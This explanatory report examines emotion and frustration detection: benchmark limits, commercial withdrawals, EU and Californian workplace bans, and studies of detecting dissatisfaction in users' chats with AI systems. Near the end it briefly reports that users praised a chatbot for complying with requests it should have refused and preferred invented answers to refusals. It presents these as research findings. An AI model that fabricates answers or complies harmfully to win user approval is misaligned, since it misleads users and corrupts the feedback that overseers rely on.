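Scores have also risen on tests that are hard to dismiss. The 2026 ABAW winners predicted the experts' ratings of valence and arousal with an average CCC of 0.62, against 0.20 for the baseline. Georgiou and colleagues list results on Hume-Reaction, a collection in which the people on video rated their own reactions. The average correlation between predicted and reported intensity was 0.31 for a 2023 system and 0.53 for a 2025 one. This is probably the most encouraging result for the uses discussed here, because the systems were predicting what people said they felt.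 It doesn't show how well such a system would do with people at work. In Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues' *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people who talked to a robot tended to keep serious, concentrated faces even when they reported positive emotions.

Language models did better than human readers in Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, but human readers are a low standard. A company that now relies on staff to judge the mood of a message might lose no accuracy by switching to a model, but its judgments would still often be wrong.

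### Emotional-intelligence tests

Language models have scored well on emotional intelligence tests that psychologists designed for people. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel et al., 2025) reports that six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, averaged 81 percent correct on five of these tests. People had averaged 56 percent in the original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions, which were about as difficult for human participants as the originals. In 2023, Xuena Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored above 89 percent of the people who took a test of emotional understanding.

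A typical question describes a situation in a sentence or two. In an invented example, a woman learns that a colleague has taken credit for her report, and the model must choose whether she most likely feels anger, guilt, relief or pride. The correct answer comes from expert judgement or from a theory of which situations cause which emotions. Other questions are about how someone should calm a friend or settle a quarrel at work.

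The models plainly encode a great deal of knowledge about what people tend to feel and why. Some questions may have been in their training data, but the quality of the new questions ChatGPT-4 wrote makes pure memorisation unlikely. This knowledge helps with emotion inference because a model that can infer likely frustration from a failed fix has an advantage over a method that only matches a list of swear words.

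But the test question includes all the relevant information about the situation, while a detector has only part of it, and the woman in the question has no private feelings that could make the answer wrong. A real programmer may be unusual and find a third failed fix funny, or may be angry about something that isn't in the chat log. An 81 percent score means that the model usually agrees with experts about how typical people feel in fully described situations. It can't be converted into a recall or a false-positive rate for anger among a company's users. Measuring those rates requires asking the users how they felt.

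### Questions to put to a published score

Suppose a vendor advertises a detector with "92 percent accuracy". The company should ask:

- Did the labels come from the people themselves, from a performer's instructions or from observers?
- How many labels were there, and what would a program that always gave the commonest one have scored?
- What were the recall and false-positive rate for anger alone, and how many angry examples did the test include?
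- Which examples did the team leave out because annotators disagreed or because a face showed a blend of emotions?
- How often would a second set of annotators have chosen the same labels?
- Did someone else hold the test answers, and were the people in the test absent from the training data?
- How far does the score fall on a collection that the system has never trained on?
- If the detector is a general language model, which version and prompt produced the score, and how much does it change when someone rewords the prompt?

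## Commercial failures and legal limits

Vendors sold emotion detectors for years without having to answer such questions. The Dutch company VicarVision first presented its FaceReader software in 2005, and other companies followed with products for advertisers, recruiters and call centres. As late as 2020, *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* noted that buyers could choose from many face classifiers but had little research comparing them.

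The cases since then went wrong in different ways. Some detectors were inaccurate, and some vendors made claims that the evidence didn't support. One bank analysed its customers' voices without telling them. In another case, the public objected to a feature that its maker found of little use.

### Eight products against human judges

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on the same 937 short videos. In 467, people posed one of Ekman's six emotions on request. The other 470 showed students reacting to film and television scenes that researchers had chosen to provoke emotion. Fourteen human judges watched every video and chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion". The judges gave the expected answer 72 percent of the time, and the products 54 percent.

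The table sets these results beside earlier tests of three of the products, which used photographs of posed faces.

| Product | Earlier test, posed photographs | Dupré and colleagues, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Facet (Emotient) | 97% | 62% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 89% | 57% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | No figure | 57% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | No figure | 55% |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | No figure | 53% |
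| Affdex (Affectiva) | 73% | 50% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | No figure | 49% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | No figure | 48% |

The two best products came close to the human judges on posed expressions, but most products did worse on the students' spontaneous reactions. Dupré and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the products mainly on posed or acted faces. They also cite an experiment in which CERT, the software that preceded Facet, recognised 89 percent of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21 percent of subtle ones, while people recognised 88 and 79 percent. A programmer irritated by a failed fix is more likely to show a subtle expression than an intense one.

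The products' confidence scores were a poorer guide to accuracy than the judges' agreement. When most of the judges chose the same emotion, they were nearly always right, but a product could be confident and wrong. Acting only on a detector's most confident labels would therefore help a company less than it might expect.

The study can't show how well any product detects real anger, because only 3 of the 470 spontaneous videos were labelled as anger. Another 196 were labelled as happiness, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right on 42 percent of the spontaneous videos. The people who built the collection, rather than the students, labelled those videos. The videos were also easy to analyse, with good lighting and faces turned to the camera.

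All eight systems did better than chance, and the versions tested are now old. Research models have improved since, at least on the collections they train on. But the best general-purpose model in Zhang, Li and colleagues' 2025 test scored about the same as Facet here. The two tests used different faces, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, buyers shouldn't assume that newer software has solved the problem.

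### HireVue drops the face

HireVue, an American company, sells software for recorded job interviews. Employers used it to score applicants on their facial movements, speech and choice of words. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, alleging that the scoring was unfair and deceptive. HireVue stopped putting facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020 and announced the change in January 2021.

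HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because its analysis of language had improved so much that the face added little to its predictions of job performance. It didn't concede that its scores had been wrong. Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, told Wired that the feature had been of some value to customers but wasn't worth the concern it caused. The company continued to analyse what applicants said.

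By HireVue's own account, facial analysis brought a small benefit and a large loss of public trust. The case is useful because HireVue compared facial analysis with the other evidence it already had, a comparison that an accuracy score alone does not provide. A company that wants to monitor its raters' faces already has their ratings, their written reasons and the answers they rated. If those predict bad ratings equally well, even an accurate emotion detector adds little.

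### Microsoft withdraws a claim

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer infer emotional states. The feature closed to new customers at once, and existing customers could use it until the end of June 2023. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, gave three reasons: experts disagreed about what emotions are, the inferences did not carry over well between uses, regions and groups of people, and the feature raised privacy concerns. In 2018, Rhue had found that the service scored Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white players.

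The main problem was the claim that the software could identify emotions. Microsoft could have kept trying to make its emotion labels more accurate, but its first reason for withdrawing them casts doubt on whether anyone could say what an accurate label would be. It also withdrew the detection of smiles, facial hair, age and gender, which are much easier to define, so validity can't have been its only concern.

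Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The exception is hard to reconcile with the first reason, because emotion labels lack an agreed definition in these tools too. It makes more sense as a judgement about consequences. Users who hear a guess about someone in front of them can compare it with the person's voice and words, and they are unlikely to do much harm if it is wrong. A filter that deletes ratings without telling anyone has none of these protections.

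### Budapest Bank and the missing consent

Budapest Bank recorded its customer-service calls and used AI software to analyse them for signs of caller dissatisfaction, among other things. Staff used the software's ranking of the calls to decide whom to ring back first. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €700,000) under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

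The bank had told callers that they were being recorded and had mentioned quality control and preventing complaints in general terms. It had not told them that software would analyse their voices for emotion, so they had no real chance to object. The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in keeping its customers and running an efficient call centre. The authority didn't accept that this interest outweighed the callers' rights, and noted that the bank had rated the processing as high-risk in its own assessment but had done little to reduce the risk.

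The bank's fault lay in what it had told people, so a perfectly accurate detector would not have changed its position. The case also shows that legal limits apply even to what looks like the mildest use of emotion inference. The software made no final decision, a person acted on each flag, and the worst outcome for most callers was a phone call. A chatbot company that flags unhappy users for its staff is doing something similar, and in Europe it needs a legal basis and a clear notice to users, even if every flag leads to help.

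### Warnings from regulators

In October 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, warned organisations against using software that infers emotion from signals such as gaze, facial movements, heartbeat and skin moisture. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The office had not yet seen any such software that complied with that law, and it worried about discrimination against people whom the software misread.

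The warning named no company and came with no fine. It also covered technologies that rest on different evidence, such as wristbands that track workers' health and cameras that screen job applicants. But its position on faces matched what Barrett and colleagues had concluded three years earlier. The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar view in July 2025, calling emotion inference dubious and risky after examining its use in customer service, wearable devices and language models.

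### Why drowsiness is easier

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include a system that warns drowsy drivers. Many systems monitor steering, because a sleepy driver tends to drift and then correct sharply. Others use a camera to measure how much of the time the driver's eyes are nearly closed. Researchers in the 1990s checked this measure against lapses of attention in people kept awake.

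Under the EU's test procedure, drivers rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The system must warn them by level 8. The test therefore compares the system's warnings with the drivers' own reports, which most emotion benchmarks lack. Researchers can also check both against visible signs, such as missed signals or a car leaving its lane.

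Drowsiness is also easier to infer than anger. A sleepy person's eyelids close no matter who is watching, and a warning is useful whatever made the driver tired. A false alarm distracts the driver for a moment and can be ignored. This doesn't prove that the warnings prevent many crashes, which depends on how drivers respond. But a company worried about careless ratings would be more justified in checking for tired raters than for angry ones.

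European law also treats emotions and physical states differently. The EU bans inferring emotions at work, but according to the law firm CMS, the ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue. CMS gives the example of software that monitors professional pilots to prevent accidents.

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the highest (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Under Article 5(1)(f), the ban covers any AI system that infers people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. A company that breaches it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever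 is higher.

The lawmakers explained the ban in recital 44, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion inference, since expressions vary between cultures and situations and even within one person. They said its main shortcomings were limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues judged the research on faces by two of the same standards, reliability and specificity.

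The recital adds that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be monitoring. This second reason explains the ban's scope better than the first. CMS notes that a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' emotions but not its staff's. Reliability can't explain this difference, since a detector is no more reliable on customers than on staff. But customers can, at least in principle, hang up, whereas staff would have to find another job to avoid being monitored.

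#### Biometric data and written text

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a facial image. The ban's own wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the guidelines apply the definition of an "emotion recognition system" given elsewhere in the Act, which does. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions, posture and typing style among the data that count.

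On this reading, the ban does not cover a system that infers emotion from written text alone. If the programmer were a paid rater in Paris, the employer could use a language model to label the comment "this is useless" as angry, but could not infer anger from how fast the rater typed it. A transcript of a spoken comment is harder to classify, because the words come from a voice recording but the tone is lost.

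The scientific case for treating text differently from faces is weak. In the customer chats that Labat and colleagues studied, outside observers agreed poorly with the writers about what the writers felt, so recital 44's concern about reliability applies to text too. The distinction is easier to defend on privacy grounds, since a rater chooses what to write in a comment box and has much less control over their face.

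The text exclusion is also less secure than it appears in many summaries. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) says that the guidelines are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice. A court that followed the literal wording of the ban could apply it to text.

#### Expressions without emotions

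The ban covers inferring an emotion but not recording an expression. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera. Counting the smiles is allowed, but using them to conclude that a presenter is happy would be emotion recognition.

This distinction gives companies an incentive to avoid naming emotions. A company could record its raters' furrowed brows, find that ratings given with a furrowed brow are less accurate, and give those ratings less weight without using the word "anger". That might avoid the ban, even though the raters would be filmed just as before. But a court might decide that the furrowed brow was a stand-in for an emotion, particularly if the company's documents discussed angry raters.

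#### Exceptions

In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers uses such as therapeutic devices but not monitoring workers' general wellbeing, so an employer may not use biometric emotion inference to look for stress, burnout or depression in its staff. A detector meant to protect employees who review violent or disturbing AI outputs is therefore probably illegal in the EU unless it qualifies as a medical or safety device.

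The Act makes no exception for consent, so an employer can't make a banned system lawful by getting its raters to agree to it. Budapest Bank, by contrast, might have stayed within the law by asking its customers for permission.

#### Notice and delayed duties

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but regulated. Since 2 August 2026, anyone using such a system has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, except in some crime-fighting uses. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight.

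The high-risk duties were due to take effect on the same date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the workplace ban or the duty to notify people. So for over a year, a company could have to tell users that software is inferring emotions from their voices without yet having to meet the Act's standards for how well the software does it.

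### California's AB 1883

Both houses of the California legislature had passed AB 1883 by 30 August 2026. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists it among the bills that Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. The law sets no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that such laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so employers have to comply from 1 January 2027.

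Accounts of the law conflict partly because legislators removed much of it before passing it. The summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, still describes limits on facial recognition, a ban on inferences from a person's gait and a right for employees to sue. The signed text on the same page contains neither the facial recognition limits nor the gait ban. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators removed these provisions.

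Under the remaining provisions, an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system). The law doesn't prohibit using such a tool "to ensure safety", but it doesn't define that phrase. It also exempts some aircraft, defence and space work where federal rules or contracts make the tool reasonably necessary.

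California's definition of a surveillance tool is much wider than the EU's category of biometric data. It covers any system that collects employees' communications, actions or behaviour other than through direct observation by a person. The word "communications" appears to extend the ban to written text. A language model that labels a rater's typed comments as angry would therefore fall under California's ban but not, on the European Commission's reading, under the EU's.

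The reasons behind the two laws also differ. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, opened by arguing that privacy "should not be a commodity that one is required to exchange" for a job. It discussed an earlier, broader version of the law, but the argument applies equally to the final version. Better detectors would weaken the European lawmakers' concern about reliability but would not answer this privacy objection. They could even strengthen it, because an accurate detector intrudes further on a worker's privacy than an inaccurate one.

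The penalties are small compared with Europe's. An employer faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by worker, day or label. If they are counted by worker, a company that monitored 1,000 raters would face at most $500,000. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, records that Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue, though the signed text still lists an employee among those who may recover a penalty.

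### Raters and users

Whether a company may infer a person's emotions depends largely on whether that person works for it. The table shows how the two laws apply to a rater at work and to someone using a chatbot in their own time.

| Person and signal | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's face, voice or typing rhythm | Banned except for medical or safety reasons | Banned for employees except to ensure safety |
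| Rater's written comments | Outside the ban on the Commission's reading | Banned for employees except to ensure safety |
| User's face or voice | Allowed with notice, and high-risk duties from December 2027 | Does not apply |
| User's messages | Outside the rules on emotion recognition | Does not apply |

Privacy law applies to every row of the table. A European chatbot company that labels its users' messages by emotion still has to tell them and have a legal basis under the GDPR. Budapest Bank broke these rules when it analyzed emotion in customers' voices. Labels that point to depression or suicidal thoughts may count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

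#### Is a rater an employee?

Many raters are freelancers who work through a data company, but their employment status matters little under the European ban. Freshfields reports that the Commission counts any setting where a person works as a workplace, and the guidelines give contractors the same protection as employees.

AB 1883 protects employees, but it defines "employ" broadly, to include engaging someone or permitting them to work. An employer can be anyone who controls a worker's pay, hours or conditions, even indirectly, or a business that obtains workers through a labour contractor. An AI company could therefore be responsible for raters whom a data company hired. California law also presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business shows otherwise, and raters have sued the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI in the state for treating them as independent contractors. A company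 that planned to infer its Californian freelancers' emotions would be relying on the courts to decide that such workers are contractors.

#### What the laws mean for each use

Both laws forbid the inference itself, whatever the company does with it afterwards. Counting emotion labels may do less harm than filtering by them, but a company that infers its raters' anger from webcam footage breaks the European ban even if it only publishes a monthly total. It would also break the California law if the raters are employees. The ranking of uses by risk of error therefore doesn't show which uses are lawful.

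Whether the laws apply can depend more on a system's method than on its purpose. A fixed list of swear words, like the one in Claude Code, may fall outside both laws because it follows rules that a person wrote and so arguably isn't AI. Such a list is one of the crudest ways to detect anger, so an employer could end up choosing a worse detector to avoid the laws.

Firing raters based on such labels would raise a further problem in California. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes SB 947, signed on the same day, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027.

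An employer can still ask its raters how they feel, or have experts check a sample of ratings for mistakes, without using a machine to infer emotions.

#### Users who are at work

The programmer with the failed fix may work for a company other than the one that makes the assistant. If the assistant's maker labels the typed message "this is useless" as angry and keeps the label to itself, AB 1883 doesn't seem to apply, because the maker doesn't employ the programmer. But if the maker sells the programmer's employer a dashboard showing which employees are frustrated, the employer would be using AI to infer its employees' emotional states, which AB 1883 forbids.

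In Europe, the dashboard would fall outside the ban as long as it used only text. If the assistant listened to the programmer's voice, even the first arrangement would be legally doubtful. The ban covers inferring emotions in the workplace and doesn't require the employer to do it, although the concern about unequal power is weaker when the employer never sees the result. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, so a company that sells a voice assistant to businesses can't rely on calling the people who speak to it "users" to avoid the ban.

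Many AI companies also test their assistants on their own engineers before release, so those engineers are both users of the product and employees of the company that collects the labels. From January, California's AB 1883 would cover an AI system that logs these engineers' frustration from their typed messages, even if it does not cover the same logging for outside customers.

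## Detecting dissatisfaction in what people write and say to AI

The European and Californian laws leave a company fairly free to look for dissatisfaction in its users' typed messages, as long as it respects privacy law. Whether the company can detect that dissatisfaction is a separate question. Much of the evidence on emotion detectors comes from photographs, podcasts and acted speech, but a smaller group of studies examines what people write and say to AI systems, as in the programmer's case.

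### Messages that follow a bad answer

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They counted a message as dissatisfied if it directly followed a marked answer, whatever its wording. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied "SHORTER" to the result. The 107 English conversations contained 824 usable messages, of which 147 (17.8 percent) counted as dissatisfied.

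A detector that called every message satisfied would be right 82 percent of the time, so accuracy says little here. The team reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. To calculate it, the detector gives each message a score, and someone works down the list from the highest score, noting precision and recall after each message. The area is roughly

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

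where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall after $n$ messages. Recall rises only when a dissatisfied message turns up, so the formula averages the precision at those points. If the first and fourth of five messages are dissatisfied, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, and the area is 0.75.

If the messages were ranked at random, precision would stay near 17.8 percent at every level of recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve would also be about 17.8 percent. The better-known ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it at chance is always 50 percent. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed that ROC curves can mislead people about a detector's reliability when what it detects is rare.

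The table gives the AUPRC in percent for three of the methods.

| What the detector saw | BERT-small | Anomaly detector | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 33.1 | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| The AI's answer before it | 32.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| Both | 33.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 |
| The user's message and their previous one | 33.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |

BERT-small is a small language model trained on the labelled messages. The anomaly detector looks for messages unlike the rest, and it did much better when it could compare a message with the same user's previous one. A score of 33 percent means that, averaged over the list, about one in three of the messages a detector picks out would follow a bad answer, compared with fewer than one in five by chance. That is informative, but it is a weak basis for deciding what a particular user thought.

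BERT-small detected dissatisfaction almost as well from the AI's answer alone as from the user's reply. On this evidence, a company might learn nearly as much by checking its AI's answers as by studying how people react to them.

Some of GPT-5.1's shortfall may come from the format of its answers. The team asked it only for a yes or a no, which gives a ranking with two levels, and told it to choose yes if the user *might* be dissatisfied. A yes-or-no detector that found half of the dissatisfied messages with 34 percent precision would score about 26 percent. GPT-5.1 did worse when the team included the AI's answer. In one case the AI had explained how to write a search function, and the user replied by pasting the next piece of code, `displaySearchResults(results)`. The GPT-based detectors mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction, though programmers routinely send messages like that.

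The dataset is also very small. Each test used about 250 messages, of which about 44 were dissatisfied. With so few, even a random order would average nearly 20 percent. The team split the messages at random, so messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. Some nearly identical messages have opposite labels. The team also had to drop 50 of 157 conversations because the user left right after the bad answer, and a detector that relies on replies could not have identified those users. In Polish, Spanish and Japanese, where the samples were even smaller, comparing a message with the previous one no longer gave the best results.

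The 17.8 percent rate of dissatisfaction also comes from conversations selected for bad answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected the English conversations for *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* by asking people to search their last 30 days of chats for ones with at least one bad answer, and paying extra for each further bad answer. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, and precision would be lower as a result.

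### Callers who repeat themselves

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on 555 real conversations with a commercial system that books appointments and routes callers. Three in-house experts labelled each conversation as frustrated or not. The company's existing detector searched for swear words, insults and other openly negative words, much like the list in Claude Code. Every conversation it flagged was frustrated, but it found only 1 percent of the frustrated conversations. Callers typically spoke about three words at a time and showed frustration more by repeating themselves than by their choice of words.

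The table gives macro-F1 for the other methods. The ranges cover prompts with and without worked examples.

| Detector | Last message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment model | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Best emotion model | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Repetition and length features | Not tested | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

The sentiment model did worse when given the whole conversation, partly because it reacted to the system's own apologies. The detector in the third row measures things like how similar successive messages are and how long the conversation runs. It doesn't measure emotion, yet it beat every model built to detect sentiment or emotion. The comparison favors it somewhat, because the team fitted it to the company's own data and used the others without adapting them.

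The large language models did best, but it isn't clear that they were detecting an emotion. Their prompt listed repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long unresolved conversations as signs of frustration. A model that follows this list will label a failed call as frustrated even if the caller stayed calm. Such labels are good enough for a company that wants to know which calls went wrong, but they don't establish how callers felt, because nobody asked the callers and the experts agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.48).

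Without worked examples, GPT-4o found 96 percent of the frustrated conversations with 74 percent precision. About a third of the conversations were frustrated. If only a tenth had been, precision would have been about 39 percent at the same error rates. All the methods raised false alarms in long negotiations over appointment times, when callers said "no" to one slot after another without being annoyed.

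These scores are far better than those of Saito and colleagues, probably partly because the experts labelled what they could see in the transcript, which is also available to a model. Saito and colleagues' users marked answers according to what they had wanted, which they may never have put into words. The phone system also had a narrower task, so its failures were easier to spot.

### A frustrated voice with neutral words

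A speaker's voice could reveal dissatisfaction that a transcript leaves out. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* varied wording and voice separately by producing four spoken versions of each of 353 tasks, pairing neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. Eight voice models labelled the tone of each of the 1,412 clips as neutral or frustrated.

When the wording was neutral, the models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1 percent of clips. Seven of the eight models detected strong acted anger in 73 to 100 percent of clips, and the eighth detected it in 21 percent. Frustrated wording alone led the models to label the tone as frustrated in 40 to 75 percent of clips, although they were instructed to ignore the words. A company that used one of these models to listen for frustration would mostly be detecting frustrated wording.

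Ten people listened to excerpts from 50 of the tasks and correctly judged whether the voice was frustrated or neutral 65.3 percent of the time. On the same excerpts, the models were right 48 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The listeners called 56 percent of the frustrated voices frustrated, but also 25 percent of the neutral ones. If one voice in ten were frustrated, only about one in five of these listeners' "frustrated" labels would be right.

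A speech synthesiser produced the clips, and each clip's "correct" label was the tone the team had told the synthesiser to use. The team asked for strong frustration, but the result was mild. One standard emotion recogniser labelled 82 percent of the frustrated clips as neutral. The models therefore missed a tone that people could partly hear, but we don't know how well they would detect frustration in a real person after repeated failed attempts.

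The team could inspect the internal workings of two of the models. Given a frustrated and a neutral version of the same task, a simple classifier reading the middle layer of the audio-processing part picked out the frustrated one 67 percent of the time in one model and 69 percent in the other, where chance is 50 percent. At the point where the models produce their answer, accuracy fell to 61 and 54 percent. The models therefore pick up some of the tone but make little use of it. Further training might change that and lead to better detectors. A classifier using only 18 acoustic measurements also reached 67 percent, so on these clips a company could have had the same signal without a large model.

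### Angry users, dissatisfied users and bad answers

Saito and colleagues treat dissatisfaction as a reaction to an answer that falls short of what the user wanted, whereas anger can be about anything. A user can therefore be dissatisfied but calm, as the person who typed "SHORTER" may well have been, or angry but satisfied, like a programmer who curses a colleague's old code while thanking the assistant for fixing it. None of these studies asked the same users about both their anger and their satisfaction, so they don't show how often users feel one without the other.

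The causes of dissatisfaction suggest that users are often dissatisfied without getting angry. In Kim and colleagues' data, 32 percent of the reasons users gave concerned ChatGPT misunderstanding what they wanted, 21 percent answers that were too general or unoriginal, 20 percent format, length or tone, and 16 percent accuracy. Most of these problems seem more likely to make users try again than make them angry. They also found that users often did nothing about a bad answer, and that 72 percent of the problems users did try to fix stayed unresolved.

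Even if a company could read users' satisfaction correctly, it wouldn't know whether the answer was good. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they preferred invented answers to refusals. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused.

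Complaints can also be mistaken. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a frustrated student who wrote "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong", but a friend's grade is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Still, frustrated messages were among the strongest signs that a student would disengage from ChatGPT, so a company has a good commercial reason to detect frustration whether or not the student is right.

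A user's silence is even harder to interpret. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged failures in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12 percent the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed. In a typical invisible failure, the AI confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, or the user leaves.

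The 79 percent figure overstates how often people hide their dissatisfaction. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain about the answer. Among longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 42 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were also invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. In addition, a model labelled what went wrong, and no user confirmed its labels.

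Even at 50 percent, a company that treated users' calm as approval would count many failures as successes. Software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because programmers can see that code doesn't run. The company is therefore more likely to learn of a programmer's dissatisfaction than of the disappointment of, say, someone who asked for a poem.

### When a correction tells more than tone

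A user who writes "SHORTER" tells the AI what is wrong with the answer and how to fix it, information that an "angry" label leaves out. Liu and colleagues looked for four kinds of negative feedback in chat logs, all similarly practical: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

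In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much feedback helps at different levels of detail. They took answers from a strong model and had a second model plant an error in each, for instance by naming the wrong programming library. That second model and a smaller one then tried to improve the flawed answers, with and without simulated feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

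| Content of the feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

An anger label can suggest that something is wrong but not what, so it is at most as useful as the feedback in the second row, which improves both models about a third as much as a full correction does. If the anger is about a deadline, the label would bring no improvement. The programmer's "this is useless" is hardly more informative than the label, and asking what went wrong would probably help the company more than reading the programmer's mood more accurately.

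Feedback from real conversations also helped. The large model resolved 89 percent of users' complaints when it was given them and 70 percent when it wasn't. For the small model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. These results are less reliable because a language model judged whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint. This method favours answers from a model that had been given the complaint, and the judgments agreed poorly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24).

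The result is partly a reply to Liu and colleagues, who had found little benefit in using the content of people's complaints. In one of their comparisons, a reward model given only the original request preferred an answer written from scratch to one written with the complaint in view 81 percent of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, it preferred each about equally often. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. In real cases where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, they found that a language-model judge preferred that answer just 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one, with ties counted as errors. Their explanation is plausible, and worrying for companies that use such judges to decide which feedback to keep. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the feedback, so they haven't shown that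 it would improve training.

Some corrections express a personal taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove this kind of feedback, which left 48 percent of what they had collected. Corrections can also be hard for software to detect. Liu and colleagues' detector, based on the small model GPT-4o-mini, found 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models may well do better.

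Tone of voice could help most when the words are ambiguous. One user in Saito and colleagues' data asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the list, and typed "5 more". A delighted user could have typed the same thing, but the two might have sounded different aloud. But the voice models did worst in such cases, because a frustrated voice mostly affected their labels when the words also expressed frustration.

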